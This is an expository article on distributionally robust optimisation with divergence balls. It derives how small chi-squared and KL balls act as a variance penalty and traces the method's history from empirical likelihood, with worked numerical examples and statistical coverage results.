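# Distributionally robust optimisation with divergence balls: regularisation at small radii, over-conservatism at large radii

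## Background: training against the worst distribution near the data

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) is a family of methods for choosing a model, or any other decision, when the probability distribution of the data is uncertain. DRO minimises the largest expected loss over a set of distributions, called the ambiguity set, rather than the expected loss under one distribution. A common choice is a ball that contains every distribution within a chosen divergence of the training data. The ball's radius largely determines how the method behaves. At a small radius, DRO acts almost like a penalty on the variance of the loss, while at a large radius a few extreme examples determine the solution.

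### Empirical risk minimisation and its two weaknesses

The ordinary way to train a model is empirical risk minimisation (ERM). Let $z_1, \dots, z_n$ be the training examples, $\theta$ the parameters of the model, and $\ell_i(\theta)$ the loss of the model on example $i$. ERM picks the parameters with the lowest average loss:

$$\min_\theta \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta).$$

ERM therefore treats the empirical distribution $\hat P_n$, which puts probability $1/n$ on each training example, as if it were the deployment distribution.

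One weakness is that the sample is finite. Among many candidate models, some fit the sample well partly by luck. Minimising the training loss tends to select these models, so the chosen model's training loss tends to understate its loss on new data. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that this effect has different names in different fields, including the optimiser's curse, optimisation bias and overfitting.

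The other weakness would remain even with unlimited data, because the data distribution may change after training. Suppose that 95% of the training examples come from one group and 5% from another, and that a classifier errs on 2% of the first group and 40% of the second. Its average error is 3.9%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the error rises to 21%, even though nothing has changed within either group. Such a change in the groups' proportions is called subpopulation shift.

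DRO answers both weaknesses with the same device. It replaces the single distribution $\hat P_n$ by an ambiguity set $\mathcal P$ and solves

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal P} \; \mathbb E_{Q}\big[\ell(\theta; Z)\big].$$

The inner maximum is the robust risk of the model. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2022), in *Frameworks and Results in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, place the problem between the older problems of stochastic optimisation, where $\mathcal P$ contains only the true distribution, and robust optimisation, where $\mathcal P$ contains every distribution on the possible outcomes. Robust optimisation therefore optimises for the worst possible outcome, regardless of its probability.

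Early ambiguity sets fixed a few moments of the distribution, such as its mean and variance. Very different distributions can share these moments, and Kuhn and colleagues point out that such sets always contain implausible distributions, even when plenty of data could rule them out. A ball around the empirical distribution avoids this because its radius can shrink as data accumulate.

### Divergence balls and the scaling of the radius

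To define a ball one needs a measure of how far a distribution $Q$ lies from $\hat P_n$. If $Q$ gives probability $q_i$ to example $i$, let $w_i = n q_i$ be the weight of that example relative to equal weighting. The weights are non-negative and average to one. An f-divergence (writers in operations research say $\phi$-divergence) takes a convex function $\phi$ with $\phi(1) = 0$ and averages it over the examples:

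$$D_\phi(Q \,\|\, \hat P_n) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi(w_i).$$

Three choices of $\phi$ matter most.

| Divergence | $\phi(w)$ | Value for weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$ | Limit of $\phi(w)/w$ for large $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | $\tfrac12 (w-1)^2$ | $\frac{1}{2n}\sum (w_i - 1)^2$ | infinite |
| Kullback-Leibler (KL) | $w \log w - w + 1$ | $\frac1n \sum w_i \log w_i$ | infinite |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert w-1 \rvert$ | $\frac{1}{2n}\sum \lvert w_i - 1\rvert$ | $\tfrac12$ |

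The last column determines whether a ball can contain examples that nobody observed. A new example has probability zero under $\hat P_n$, so its relative weight is infinite. If $Q$ gives it probability $a$, the general definition adds $a$ times the limit of $\phi(w)/w$ to the divergence. For chi-squared and KL that limit is infinite, so any positive $a$ puts $Q$ outside every ball of finite radius, and the ball contains only reweightings of the training examples. Under total variation, by contrast, moving a share $a$ of the probability to new points adds only $a$ to the divergence, half from the points that gain and half from the examples that lose. An unrestricted total variation ball can therefore include new examples, though many authors explicitly exclude them.

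In an earlier version of their survey, *Distributionally Robust Optimization: A Review* (2019), Rahimian and Mehrotra use "popping" for when an outcome with zero nominal probability receives positive probability in the worst case, and "suppressing" for when an observed outcome receives zero probability. Chi-squared and KL balls rule out popping. They allow suppressing because $\phi(0)$ is finite for both (one half for chi-squared, one for KL), so if the ball is large enough, the worst case can give part of the data zero probability.

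A chi-squared or KL ball can therefore represent a change in how common each kind of example is, but not a kind of example that is missing from the training data. Balls based on optimal transport, such as Wasserstein balls, allow the data points themselves to move and address a different problem.

The radius $r$ always refers below to the chi-squared divergence with the factor one half, so that a ball of radius $r$ contains the reweightings with

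$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \tfrac12 (w_i-1)^2 \le r.$$

Sources differ on whether to include the factor of one half in the chi-squared divergence. Kuhn and colleagues omit it, which doubles every radius, so their ball of radius 0.2 is the ball of radius 0.1 here. *Robust Solutions of Optimization Problems Affected by Uncertain Probabilities* (Ben-Tal, den Hertog and colleagues, 2011) lists both versions. The factor gives $\phi$ a second derivative of one at $w = 1$, the same as for KL, and for small radii only that second derivative matters.

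Some reference points help in reading the numbers. At $r = 0$ the ball contains only the empirical distribution, and DRO is ERM. At $r = (n-1)/2$ it contains every reweighting, including the one that puts all the weight on a single example. In between, changing the share of a group from $p$ to $q$ while leaving its inside alone requires

$$r = \frac{(q-p)^2}{2p(1-p)}.$$

Raising the 5% group above to 10% takes a radius of only 0.026, but raising it to 50% takes 2.13. A ball of that larger radius also contains every other reweighting of the same size, most of which correspond to no recognisable group.

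### The dual form and the worst-case weights

The inner maximum runs over $n$ weights, which would be awkward to solve afresh at every step of training. Duality turns it into a minimisation over two numbers. Introduce a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ for the limit on the divergence and a multiplier $\eta$ for the condition that the weights average to one. The Lagrangian is then

$$\lambda r + \eta + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \Big[ w_i(\ell_i - \eta) - \lambda\phi(w_i)\Big].$$

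Each weight now appears in a term of its own, so one can maximise the terms separately. The result involves the convex conjugate of $\phi$, defined as $\phi^*(s) = \max_{t\ge0}\{st - \phi(t)\}$, and the robust risk equals

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0,\;\eta}\;\; \lambda r + \eta + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \phi^*\!\Big(\frac{\ell_i-\eta}{\lambda}\Big).$$

Ben-Tal and colleagues prove this form for general $\phi$-divergences. Because this form is a minimum, one can merge it with the outer minimisation over $\theta$ and solve a single problem, which is convex if every loss is convex in $\theta$.

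For KL and chi-squared, one of the two numbers drops out. The conjugate for KL is $e^s - 1$, and solving for $\eta$ leaves

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \;\; \lambda r + \lambda \log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big).$$

For chi-squared the conjugate is $s + s^2/2$ when $s \ge -1$ and $-\tfrac12$ below that. Shifting $\eta$ by $\lambda$ and then solving for $\lambda$ gives

$$\min_{\eta}\;\; \eta + \sqrt{1+2r}\,\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)^2\Big)^{1/2}.$$

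The same calculation yields the weights of the worst distribution. Each one is the derivative of the conjugate at $(\ell_i - \eta)/\lambda$, which comes to

$$w_i^{\text{KL}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i/\lambda}}{\frac1n\sum_j e^{\ell_j/\lambda}}, \qquad w_i^{\chi^2} = \frac{\max(\ell_i-\eta,\,0)}{\lambda}.$$

Under KL, the weight of an example grows exponentially with its loss, and every example keeps some weight until the ball is large enough to put all the weight on the highest loss. Under chi-squared, the weight grows linearly with the loss above a threshold $\eta$, and examples with losses below $\eta$ get no weight. Under total variation restricted to the observed examples, the worst case moves a share $r$ of the probability from the examples with the lowest losses to the example with the highest.

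A small calculation makes the shapes visible. Take a model with losses of 0, 1, 2 and 5 on four training examples.

| Ball | Weight at loss 0 | at loss 1 | at loss 2 | at loss 5 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Chi-squared, radius 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.76 | 1.00 | 1.72 | 2.84 |
| KL, radius 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 1.79 | 2.87 |
| Chi-squared, radius 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 | 3.41 | 4.56 |
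| KL, radius 1 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.23 | 3.63 | 4.68 |

At radius 0.1 the two divergences nearly agree. *Robustness Measures in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) gives the general reason in an expansion of the conjugate near zero,

$$\phi^*(s) = s + \frac{s^2}{2\phi''(1)} + o(s^2),$$

so that for small radii the choice among smooth divergences comes down to one constant. At radius 1 they part ways. The chi-squared ball has dropped half of the data, which in this example starts to happen at a radius of 0.44, while the KL ball keeps all four examples but puts about nine tenths of the probability on one of them.

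When the worst distribution is unique, the gradient of the robust risk is the average of the gradients on the individual examples, weighted by their worst-case weights. Training with a divergence ball is thus training on reweighted data, where the weights change as the losses change.

The size of the model affects how much reweighting the training examples can change the average loss. An underparameterised model is too small to fit every example exactly, so some losses stay higher than others. An overparameterised model has more parameters than there are training examples and can fit them all. If training brings the loss on every example to zero or practically zero, the model interpolates the data, and the average loss is then zero or practically zero under every distribution in the ball.

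### Covering sampling error and covering real change

A ball of a given radius is the same mathematical object whatever its purpose, but people choose the radius for two quite different reasons.

In the small-radius regime the ball covers sampling error only. The data in use come from the same distribution as the training data, and the ball needs to be just large enough to allow for the luck of the draw. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, and the radius shrinks with it, usually as $r = \rho/n$ with the scaled radius $\rho$ held constant. Ben-Tal and colleagues derive such a radius from a confidence level. If the data fall into $m$ categories, a ball that contains the true probabilities with approximate confidence $1-\alpha$ has

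$$r = \frac{\phi''(1)}{2n}\,\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha},$$

where $\chi^2_{m-1,\,1-\alpha}$ is the corresponding percentile of the chi-squared distribution with $m-1$ degrees of freedom. With ten categories, 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the radius is about 0.0085.

A smaller ball is enough to bound a single average. Owen (1988), in *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Intervals for a Single Functional*, proved that one degree of freedom is enough for the mean, however many distinct values the data take. At 95% confidence this means $\rho = 1.92$, or $r = 0.0019$ for 1,000 examples. The ball only has to contain a reweighting of the data whose average matches the true average, so it need not contain the true distribution.

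In the fixed-radius regime, the ball represents a real difference between the training distribution and the one met in use, and $r$ stays constant as the sample grows. It doesn't shrink because we can't learn from more training data how large that difference will be. The radii are also much larger. The small group's shift from 5% to 50% needed a radius of 2.13, about a thousand times the radius that covers sampling error in the average of 1,000 examples. We have to choose the radius by judging which changes are plausible, since it can't be looked up in a percentile table.

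A constant radius can be meant to protect against sampling error rather than a real change in the distribution. Kuhn and colleagues describe a result by Van Parys, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn in which a ball of constant radius under reverse KL, the divergence with its two arguments swapped, gives this protection with a probability of failure that falls exponentially in the sample size. That is a far stricter demand than 95% confidence. Comparing two radii therefore requires knowing what each is for, since a ball that is needlessly wide for one purpose may be too narrow for the other.

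### From empirical likelihood to robust optimisation

The worst-case approach is older than divergence balls. In 1958 Herbert Scarf used it to study how much stock a newsvendor should order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The balls arose separately in statistics, from efforts to construct confidence intervals without assuming a particular family of distributions. Owen credits the first use of empirical likelihood ratios to Thomas and Grunkemeier, who in 1975 used them to build intervals for survival probabilities and argued heuristically for their coverage. Owen's own paper proved the coverage result for the mean.

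Owen worked with the likelihood of a reweighted sample relative to the equally weighted one, which is the product of the weights $w_i$. He kept all reweightings whose ratio stays above a cutoff $c$, and took the smallest and largest mean among them as the ends of the interval. Taking logarithms turns the condition into

$$-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\log w_i \le -\frac{\log c}{n},$$

which is a divergence ball (the divergence is reverse KL, also known as Burg entropy) with a radius proportional to $1/n$. The upper end of the interval is the inner maximum of a DRO problem, with the measured quantity in place of the loss. Owen proved that the interval covers the true mean with the intended probability in large samples, provided that the third absolute moment is finite.

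Owen also explained why the distributions must put all their probability on the observed points. If even a little probability could go anywhere, placing it on a sufficiently distant point could make the mean arbitrarily large, and the interval would become the whole real line. His own example suggests that outliers can still have a large influence under this restriction. Among 20 of Simon Newcomb's measurements of the passage time of light, most lie between 20 and 30 and one lies at −44. The lower end of an interval for the mean comes from giving extra weight to that reading. Two years later, *Empirical Likelihood Ratio Confidence Regions* (Owen, 1990) extended the method to vectors and used convex duality to reduce the computation to unconstrained convex minimisation.

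Machine learning researchers took up the idea to handle real changes in distribution. In *Robust Supervised Learning*, Bagnell (2005) observed that applications from robotics to medical diagnosis violate the assumption that training and test distributions are identical. He considered test distributions that differ from the training distribution by a bounded amount, and derived an algorithm that wraps around existing supervised learning methods.

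Meanwhile, operations researchers had used particular divergences for specific problems, such as KL for choosing portfolios and chi-squared for managing inventories. Ben-Tal and colleagues (2013) covered these cases with one theory. They defined the ball for a general $\phi$, tied its radius to a confidence level, and showed that for most of the usual divergences the robust version of a linear problem can still be solved in polynomial time. With chi-squared it becomes a conic quadratic program, a standard type of convex problem. The paper was a working paper in 2011 and appeared in *Management Science* in 2013. By then the name "distributionally robust optimisation", which Rahimian and Mehrotra trace to Erick Delage and Yinyu Ye, was already in use.

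## Theory of small radii: the ball as a variance penalty

Over a small chi-squared ball, the robust risk of a model equals its average loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation of its losses. Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove this with the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality and bound the error when the ball is too large for the formula to be exact.

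### Derivation from the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality

Fix a model. Let $\bar\ell$ be the average of its losses $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$ and let $s^2 = \frac1n\sum_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2$ be their variance. Write each relative weight as $w_i = 1 + u_i$, so that $u_i$ is the departure from equal weighting. The weights average to one, so the $u_i$ sum to zero, and the condition for membership of the ball becomes

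$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2 \le 2r.$$

The weighted average of the losses is then

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i\ell_i \;=\; \bar\ell + \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell).$$

Subtracting $\bar\ell$ in the last step changes nothing because the $u_i$ sum to zero. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the average product of two lists of numbers is at most the product of their root mean squares. Hence

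$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i(\ell_i-\bar\ell) \;\le\; \Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n u_i^2\Big)^{1/2}\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n(\ell_i-\bar\ell)^2\Big)^{1/2} \;\le\; \sqrt{2r}\,s.$$

So the robust risk is never more than $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r s^2}$, whatever the radius. Both inequalities become equalities when the $u_i$ are proportional to $\ell_i-\bar\ell$ and use up the whole radius, which means

$$w_i = 1 + \sqrt{2r}\;\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{s}.$$

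Each example gains or loses weight in proportion to how many standard deviations its loss lies above or below the average. These weights average to one and lie on the edge of the ball, so they are the worst case unless one of them is negative. The smallest weight belongs to the smallest loss $\ell_{\min}$, and it is non-negative when $\sqrt{2r}\,(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})\le s$. The result is therefore

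$$\max_{w \text{ in the ball}} \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\ell_i = \bar\ell+\sqrt{2r s^2} \qquad\text{whenever}\qquad r \le \frac{s^2}{2(\bar\ell-\ell_{\min})^2}.$$

If all losses are equal, the variance is zero, reweighting cannot change the average, and the formula holds at every radius.

Kuhn and colleagues extend the upper bound in *Distributionally Robust Optimization* from samples to any reference distribution under which the loss has a finite expectation. They also point out that the usual name, variance regularisation, is slightly loose, since the penalty is a standard deviation. The two kinds of penalty are closely related, because

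$$\sqrt{2rs^2} = \min_{\lambda>0}\Big\{\lambda r + \frac{s^2}{2\lambda}\Big\}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the multiplier on the radius from the dual form. If we fix $\lambda$ and subtract $\lambda$ times the divergence from the weighted loss, instead of limiting the divergence to $r$, the worst case is $\bar\ell+s^2/(2\lambda)$ as long as no weight turns negative, so the penalty is on the variance itself. If we fix $r$ instead, the coefficient on the variance depends on the spread of the losses.

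In the small-radius regime, $r=\rho/n$ and the penalty becomes $\sqrt{2\rho}\,s/\sqrt n$, where $s/\sqrt n$ is the standard error of the average loss. At $\rho=1.92$, the value from Owen's theorem, the multiplier $\sqrt{2\rho}$ is 1.96. For a model fixed in advance, the robust risk is therefore the upper end of the textbook 95% confidence interval for its expected loss. Minimising the robust risk selects the model with the lowest upper limit.

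### An example with five losses

If a model has losses of 0, 1, 1, 2 and 6 on five training examples, the average is 2, the variance is 4.4 and the standard deviation is about 2.10. At $r=0.02$ the factor $\sqrt{2r}$ is 0.2, so the penalty is 0.42 and the robust risk is 2.42.

| Radius | Weight at loss 0 | at each loss of 1 | at loss 2 | at loss 6 | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ERM) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
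| 0.02 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 1.38 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 1.85 | 2.94 |
| 0.3 | 0.26 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 2.48 | 3.62 |
| 0.55 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 4.20 |

The example with loss 2 keeps its weight throughout because its loss equals the average. The penalty grows with the square root of the radius, so it rises fastest near zero. Increasing the radius from 0 to 0.02 adds 0.42 to the robust risk, while increasing it from 0.02 to 0.04 adds only 0.17.

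The formula is exact up to $r = 4.4/(2\cdot 2^2) = 0.55$, where the weight of the smallest loss reaches zero. At that radius, the example with loss 6 has three fifths of the probability, three times its original share, so the variance formula can be exact even when the reweighting is large.

### When a weight would turn negative

The limit on the radius depends on how many standard deviations the smallest loss lies below the average. Unusually large losses do not make the formula fail. If a model has a loss of 1 on one example out of 100 and a loss of 0 on the rest, the formula is exact up to $r=49.5$, the radius at which the ball contains every possible reweighting. With the two values swapped, so that 99 examples have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 0, the formula fails above $r=0.005$. When losses cannot be negative, $\bar\ell-\ell_{\min}$ is at most $\bar\ell$, so the formula is exact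 whenever $r\le s^2/(2\bar\ell^2)$. Models that do well on most examples and badly on a few easily satisfy this condition.

For radii beyond the limit, Duchi and Namkoong bound the error. If the losses always lie in an interval of length $M$, then

$$\max\big\{\sqrt{2r s^2}-2Mr,\;0\big\} \;\le\; \text{robust risk}-\bar\ell \;\le\; \sqrt{2r s^2}.$$

A simple choice of weights shows why the error is of order $r$. Let $D=\bar\ell-\ell_{\min}$. If some of the ideal weights would be negative, we can shrink all the departures $u_i$ by a common factor until the smallest weight is zero. The resulting weights, $w_i = 1+(\ell_i-\bar\ell)/D$, lie inside the ball and give a weighted loss of $\bar\ell+s^2/D$. This falls short of the formula by $\sqrt{2r}\,s-s^2/D$, which is at most $Dr/2$ for any $s$. Since $D\le M$, the shortfall is at most $Mr/2$, within the bound of $2Mr$.

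With $r=\rho/n$, the penalty shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and the error like $1/n$. For losses between 0 and 1 with variance 0.1, a sample of 1,000 and $\rho=1.92$, the penalty is 0.020 and the error is at most 0.004. In most samples the error is zero, because the formula is exact whenever the sample variance exceeds 0.0038, far below the true variance. For a fixed $\rho$ and a large enough sample, Duchi and Namkoong show that the formula is exact except with probability at most $\exp(-n\sigma^2/11M^2)$, where $\sigma^2$ is the true variance of the loss. In the example this bound is about one in 9,000.

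So far the model has been fixed, but training compares many models, and an expansion that holds for each model separately may still fail for some of them in any given sample. Duchi and Namkoong's second theorem covers a whole class of models at once. With probability at least $1-3e^{-t}$, the formula is exact for every model in the class whose loss has a true variance of at least

$$\tau^2 = \frac{4\rho M^2}{n} + C\Big[\mathfrak R_n^2\log^3 n + \frac{M^2}{n}\,(t+\log\log n)\Big].$$

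The constant $C$ is universal, and $\mathfrak R_n$ is the Rademacher complexity of the class, which measures how closely its models' losses can follow a sequence of random plus and minus signs. More flexible classes can follow such noise more closely, so their threshold is higher.

For a model with $d$ parameters whose loss changes at a bounded rate as the parameters change, $\mathfrak R_n$ is at most of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The threshold is then roughly $d/n$, up to logarithmic factors and the scale of the problem, so it is low when $n$ is much larger than $d$ and useless when $d$ approaches $n$. Counting parameters can be too crude, since Duchi and Namkoong obtain a threshold that does not depend on $d$ for linear classifiers whose inputs and coefficients have bounded Euclidean length.

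The theorem leaves $C$ unspecified, so the threshold cannot be computed for a given problem. For a particular trained model, however, the average, variance and minimum of its training losses determine whether the formula is exact. The two-sided bound above holds for every model in every sample, so even below the threshold the robust risk lies within $2M\rho/n$ of the formula, a small error when the radius is small.

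### Other smooth divergences

Nothing in the leading term is special to chi-squared. As noted earlier, only the curvature of a smooth $\phi$ at 1 matters when the radius is small, so a small ball for any such divergence is nearly a chi-squared ball of radius $r/\phi''(1)$. For bounded losses this gives

$$\text{robust risk} = \bar\ell + \sqrt{\frac{2r}{\phi''(1)}\,s^2} + o(\sqrt r),$$

where $o(\sqrt r)$ stands for an error that shrinks faster than $\sqrt r$. Kuhn and colleagues prove this for general reference distributions, with $\phi$ scaled so that $\phi''(1)=2$. They credit earlier versions for empirical distributions to Lam, who treated KL, and to Duchi and colleagues, who treated other divergences.

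Their proof bounds the robust risk from below and above. For the lower bound, they take the chi-squared weights, shrink their deviations from one slightly so that the weights fit into the ball, and compute the weighted loss. For the upper bound, they replace $\phi$ by a smaller function that is quadratic near 1 and linear further out, and apply duality. The lower bound uses the assumption that losses are bounded, which keeps every weight close to one when the radius is small. This assumption holds automatically on a finite sample.

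The KL ball shows what the remainder looks like. In its dual form, the logarithm of the average exponential has the expansion

$$\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{\ell_i/\lambda}\Big) = \bar\ell+\frac{s^2}{2\lambda}+\frac{\kappa_3}{6\lambda^2}+\cdots,$$

where $\kappa_3$ is the average cubed deviation of the losses from their mean. Minimising $\lambda r$ plus the first two terms over $\lambda$ gives $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2rs^2}$ again. The third term then adds about $r\kappa_3/(3s^2)$, so the KL ball charges extra for losses with a long upper tail. For the five losses above, $\kappa_3$ is 10.8 and the addition at $r=0.02$ is about 0.016. The exact KL robust risk is 2.43, against 2.42 for chi-squared, with weights of 0.82, 0.90, 0.90, 0.98 and 1.40.

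For a Gaussian distribution, all terms after the variance vanish, so if the ball is centred on a Gaussian instead of a sample and the loss is linear in the data, the KL robust risk equals the mean loss plus $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations at every radius $r$. The worst distribution is a Gaussian with the same variance whose average loss is $\sqrt{2r}$ standard deviations higher. Kuhn and colleagues note that the general theorem does not apply here because the loss is unbounded, but that the formula still holds because the KL function grows faster than linearly.

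### Total variation penalises the range

The function for total variation, $\tfrac12\lvert w-1\rvert$, has a kink at 1 and so has no curvature there. Its small balls behave differently. Restricted to the observed examples, the worst case only moves probability from the lowest losses to the highest, so as long as $r$ is no more than the share of the example with the lowest loss, the robust risk is

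$$\bar\ell + r\,(\ell_{\max}-\ell_{\min}).$$

In the five-loss example, moving 2% of the probability from the smallest loss to the largest raises the expected loss from 2 to $2+0.02\cdot6=2.12$. The weights of those two examples become 0.9 and 1.1, and the other three stay at 1.

The worst-case average loss is 2.12 for total variation and 2.42 for chi-squared, mostly because the two radii are in different units. At a radius of 0.02, the worst-case weights move 7.6% of the probability under chi-squared, nearly four times the 2% moved under total variation. More importantly, the chi-squared penalty depends on the variance of the losses, while the total variation penalty depends only on their range. If the losses change to 0, 0, 0, 4 and 6, the average stays at 2 and the range at 6, but the variance rises to 6.4. The chi-squared penalty then rises from 0.42 to 0.51, but the total variation penalty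 stays at 0.12. The total variation penalty also grows in proportion to the radius, whereas the chi-squared penalty grows with its square root.

### Convexity and direct variance penalties

If the variance penalty is what matters, one could add it to the training loss directly. Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, proposed exactly this. Their method chooses the model that minimises

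$$\bar\ell+\lambda\sqrt{\frac{V_n}{n}},$$

where $V_n$ is the sample variance with divisor $n-1$ and $\lambda$ is here a tuning constant. Apart from the divisor, this is the small-ball formula with $\lambda=\sqrt{2\rho}$.

They derived the penalty from a confidence bound. For a model with losses between 0 and 1, the expected loss exceeds the training loss by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2V_n\ln(2/\delta)}{n}}+\frac{7\ln(2/\delta)}{3(n-1)}$$

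with probability at least $1-\delta$. The more familiar Hoeffding bound allows the same margin for every model, however much its losses vary.

Maurer and Pontil raise the objection that a high-variance model's training loss may overestimate its expected loss as easily as underestimate it, so there seems to be no reason to prefer the lower-variance of two models with the same training loss. Part of the answer is that minimising the training loss favours models whose training loss happens to fall below their expected loss, and this gap can be larger when the variance is high. They also concede that the penalty does harm when the better models have the larger variances, though they consider that situation somewhat unnatural.

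Their small simulation avoided that problem by design. Each of 500 candidate models had two equally likely losses, whose average and spread were drawn independently at random. At each of several sample sizes between 10 and 500, the penalised method with $\lambda=2.5$, which corresponds to $\rho\approx3.1$, chose models with lower expected loss than ERM did, on average over 10,000 random problems. The advantage was consistent but small compared with the best model's expected loss of about one quarter.

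The direct penalty can make the problem hard to solve. ERM with a convex loss is a convex problem, so every local minimum is global, but the standard deviation of a convex loss need not be convex. Duchi and Namkoong illustrate this with the loss $\lvert\theta-X\rvert$, where $X$ takes the values $-2,-1,0,1,2$ with equal probability. The standard deviation has two minima of 0.71, at $\theta=\pm0.25$. It rises to 0.75 between them and is constant at 1.41 beyond $\pm2$. Maurer and Pontil called the lack of an efficient implementation perhaps the most pressing open issue for their method. Kuhn and colleagues cite a result by Ahmed (2006) that even simple problems with a mean-variance objective can be NP-hard when the loss is convex, so no efficient general algorithm is likely to exist.

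The robust risk avoids the problem. If the losses are convex in $\theta$, their weighted average is convex for any fixed set of non-negative weights. The robust risk is the maximum of these averages, so it is convex too. This holds for any radius and any divergence.

As the derivation above shows, the direct penalty $\bar\ell+\sqrt{2r}\,s$ is also a maximum over reweightings, but it allows negative weights. A negative weight makes a convex loss concave, which is the source of the non-convexity. Negative weights also allow the objective to improve when the model gets worse, whereas robust risk can never fall when a loss rises. With the five losses and $r=1$, the direct penalty gives an objective of 4.97. Raising the smallest loss from 0 to 0.5, with the others unchanged, lowers the objective to 4.94.

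At small radii, minimising the robust risk is a tractable substitute for minimising the variance-penalised loss. The two objectives are equal when all weights are non-negative, and otherwise the robust risk is lower.

### Shifts, changes of coordinates and norm penalties

Common regularisers such as ridge and lasso penalise the size of the parameters and so pull them towards zero. The penalty from a divergence ball depends on the parameters only through the losses. It favours models whose losses are similar across examples, and these models may have larger parameters.

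Suppose we estimate a single number $\theta$ with squared loss from the data 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10. ERM returns the average, 2. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.02 raises the weight of the last example from 1 to 1.4 and returns the reweighted average, 2.8, which is further from zero. A ridge penalty of $0.1\,\theta^2$ instead shrinks the estimate to 1.82.

Adding 100 to every data point moves the robust estimate by exactly 100, to 102.8, because the losses depend only on the differences between $\theta$ and the data. The ridge estimate becomes 92.7, which is below every observation. Duchi and Namkoong make the same point about a median problem in which the best parameter is zero. Ridge and lasso penalties improve on ERM there but, unlike the robust method, lose efficiency when all the data shift by a constant.

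A similar invariance holds for linear predictors. If the loss depends on the inputs $x$ only through $\theta^\top x$, replacing $x$ with $Ax$ for any invertible matrix $A$ and $\theta$ with $(A^{-1})^\top\theta$ leaves every prediction and loss unchanged, and therefore the robust risk too. For example, recording a height in centimetres instead of metres divides its coefficient by 100 but doesn't change the fitted predictions. Under a ridge penalty, the same change of units divides that coefficient's contribution to the penalty by 10,000 and alters the fit. Both invariances require unrestricted parameters, because a fixed bound on their size would make the fit depend on the choice of origin and scale.

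Wasserstein balls let the data points themselves move, so their robust risk depends on how quickly the loss changes with its input. For a type-1 ball, the penalty is at most the radius times the loss's maximum rate of change. In a linear model, that rate is proportional to a norm of the coefficients, so Wasserstein balls often lead to norm penalties like those in ridge and lasso.

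## Statistical theory: what a small ball guarantees and what it costs

For a model fixed in advance, the robust risk over a small ball is the upper end of a confidence interval for its expected loss. Training picks the model after seeing the data, so this guarantee does not automatically apply. In large samples, the lowest robust risk is still a reliable upper bound. The model that attains it is better than the ERM model in some problems, but generally not in smooth problems with plenty of data.

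### The radius as a confidence level

Let $R(\theta)$ be the expected loss of a model under the true distribution, and let $\theta^\star$ be the model with the lowest expected loss. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong (2016), in *Statistics of Robust Optimization*, use the lowest robust risk,

$$u_n = \min_\theta\;\max_{Q \text{ in the ball of radius } \rho/n}\mathbb E_Q[\ell(\theta;Z)],$$

as an upper bound on $R(\theta^\star)$. They prove that if the best model is unique and the losses vary smoothly enough with $\theta$, then

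$$\Pr\big(R(\theta^\star)\le u_n\big)\;\to\;\Phi\big(\sqrt{2\rho}\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the distribution function of the standard normal. For 95% confidence we need $\sqrt{2\rho}=1.645$, so $\rho$ is about 1.35 (2.71 in their scaling, which doubles the divergence). With 1,000 examples the radius is about 0.00135. The larger value of 1.92 given earlier belongs to a two-sided interval, which leaves a 2.5% chance of error at each end instead of 5% at one.

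Selection has little effect here because, in a large sample, only models close to $\theta^\star$ can have the lowest robust risk. Their losses are nearly the same as those of $\theta^\star$, so choosing among them shifts the minimum by much less than a standard error. For the same reason, $u_n$ is also an approximate 95% bound on the expected loss of the model that training returns. The method does not require a separate estimate of the variance.

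If several models are tied for best, minimisation tends to select the one that looks best on the sample by chance, and the coverage falls. Duchi and colleagues show that the coverage then converges to the probability that the bound holds for all of the best models at once. For two such models with independent losses, this is $0.95^2$, or about 90%, and for ten it is about 60%.

Dependence between examples also lowers coverage. In data from a Markov chain, successive losses may be correlated, and the ball is not adjusted for this. If the correlation between losses $k$ steps apart is $0.5^k$, the variance of the average is three times as large as for independent data, and a nominal 95% two-sided interval covers the true value only 74% of the time. Duchi and colleagues correct for the dependence by splitting the data into consecutive blocks and using the spread of the blocks' bounds to set the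 margin.

They also simulated how quickly the coverage approaches its limit. They drew 1,250 datasets at each sample size and computed nominal 95% two-sided intervals with $u_n$ as the upper end. The problems were choosing a portfolio of 20 assets, stocking 20 products under uncertain demand (a newsvendor problem), and estimating the average loss among the worst outcomes (the conditional value-at-risk).

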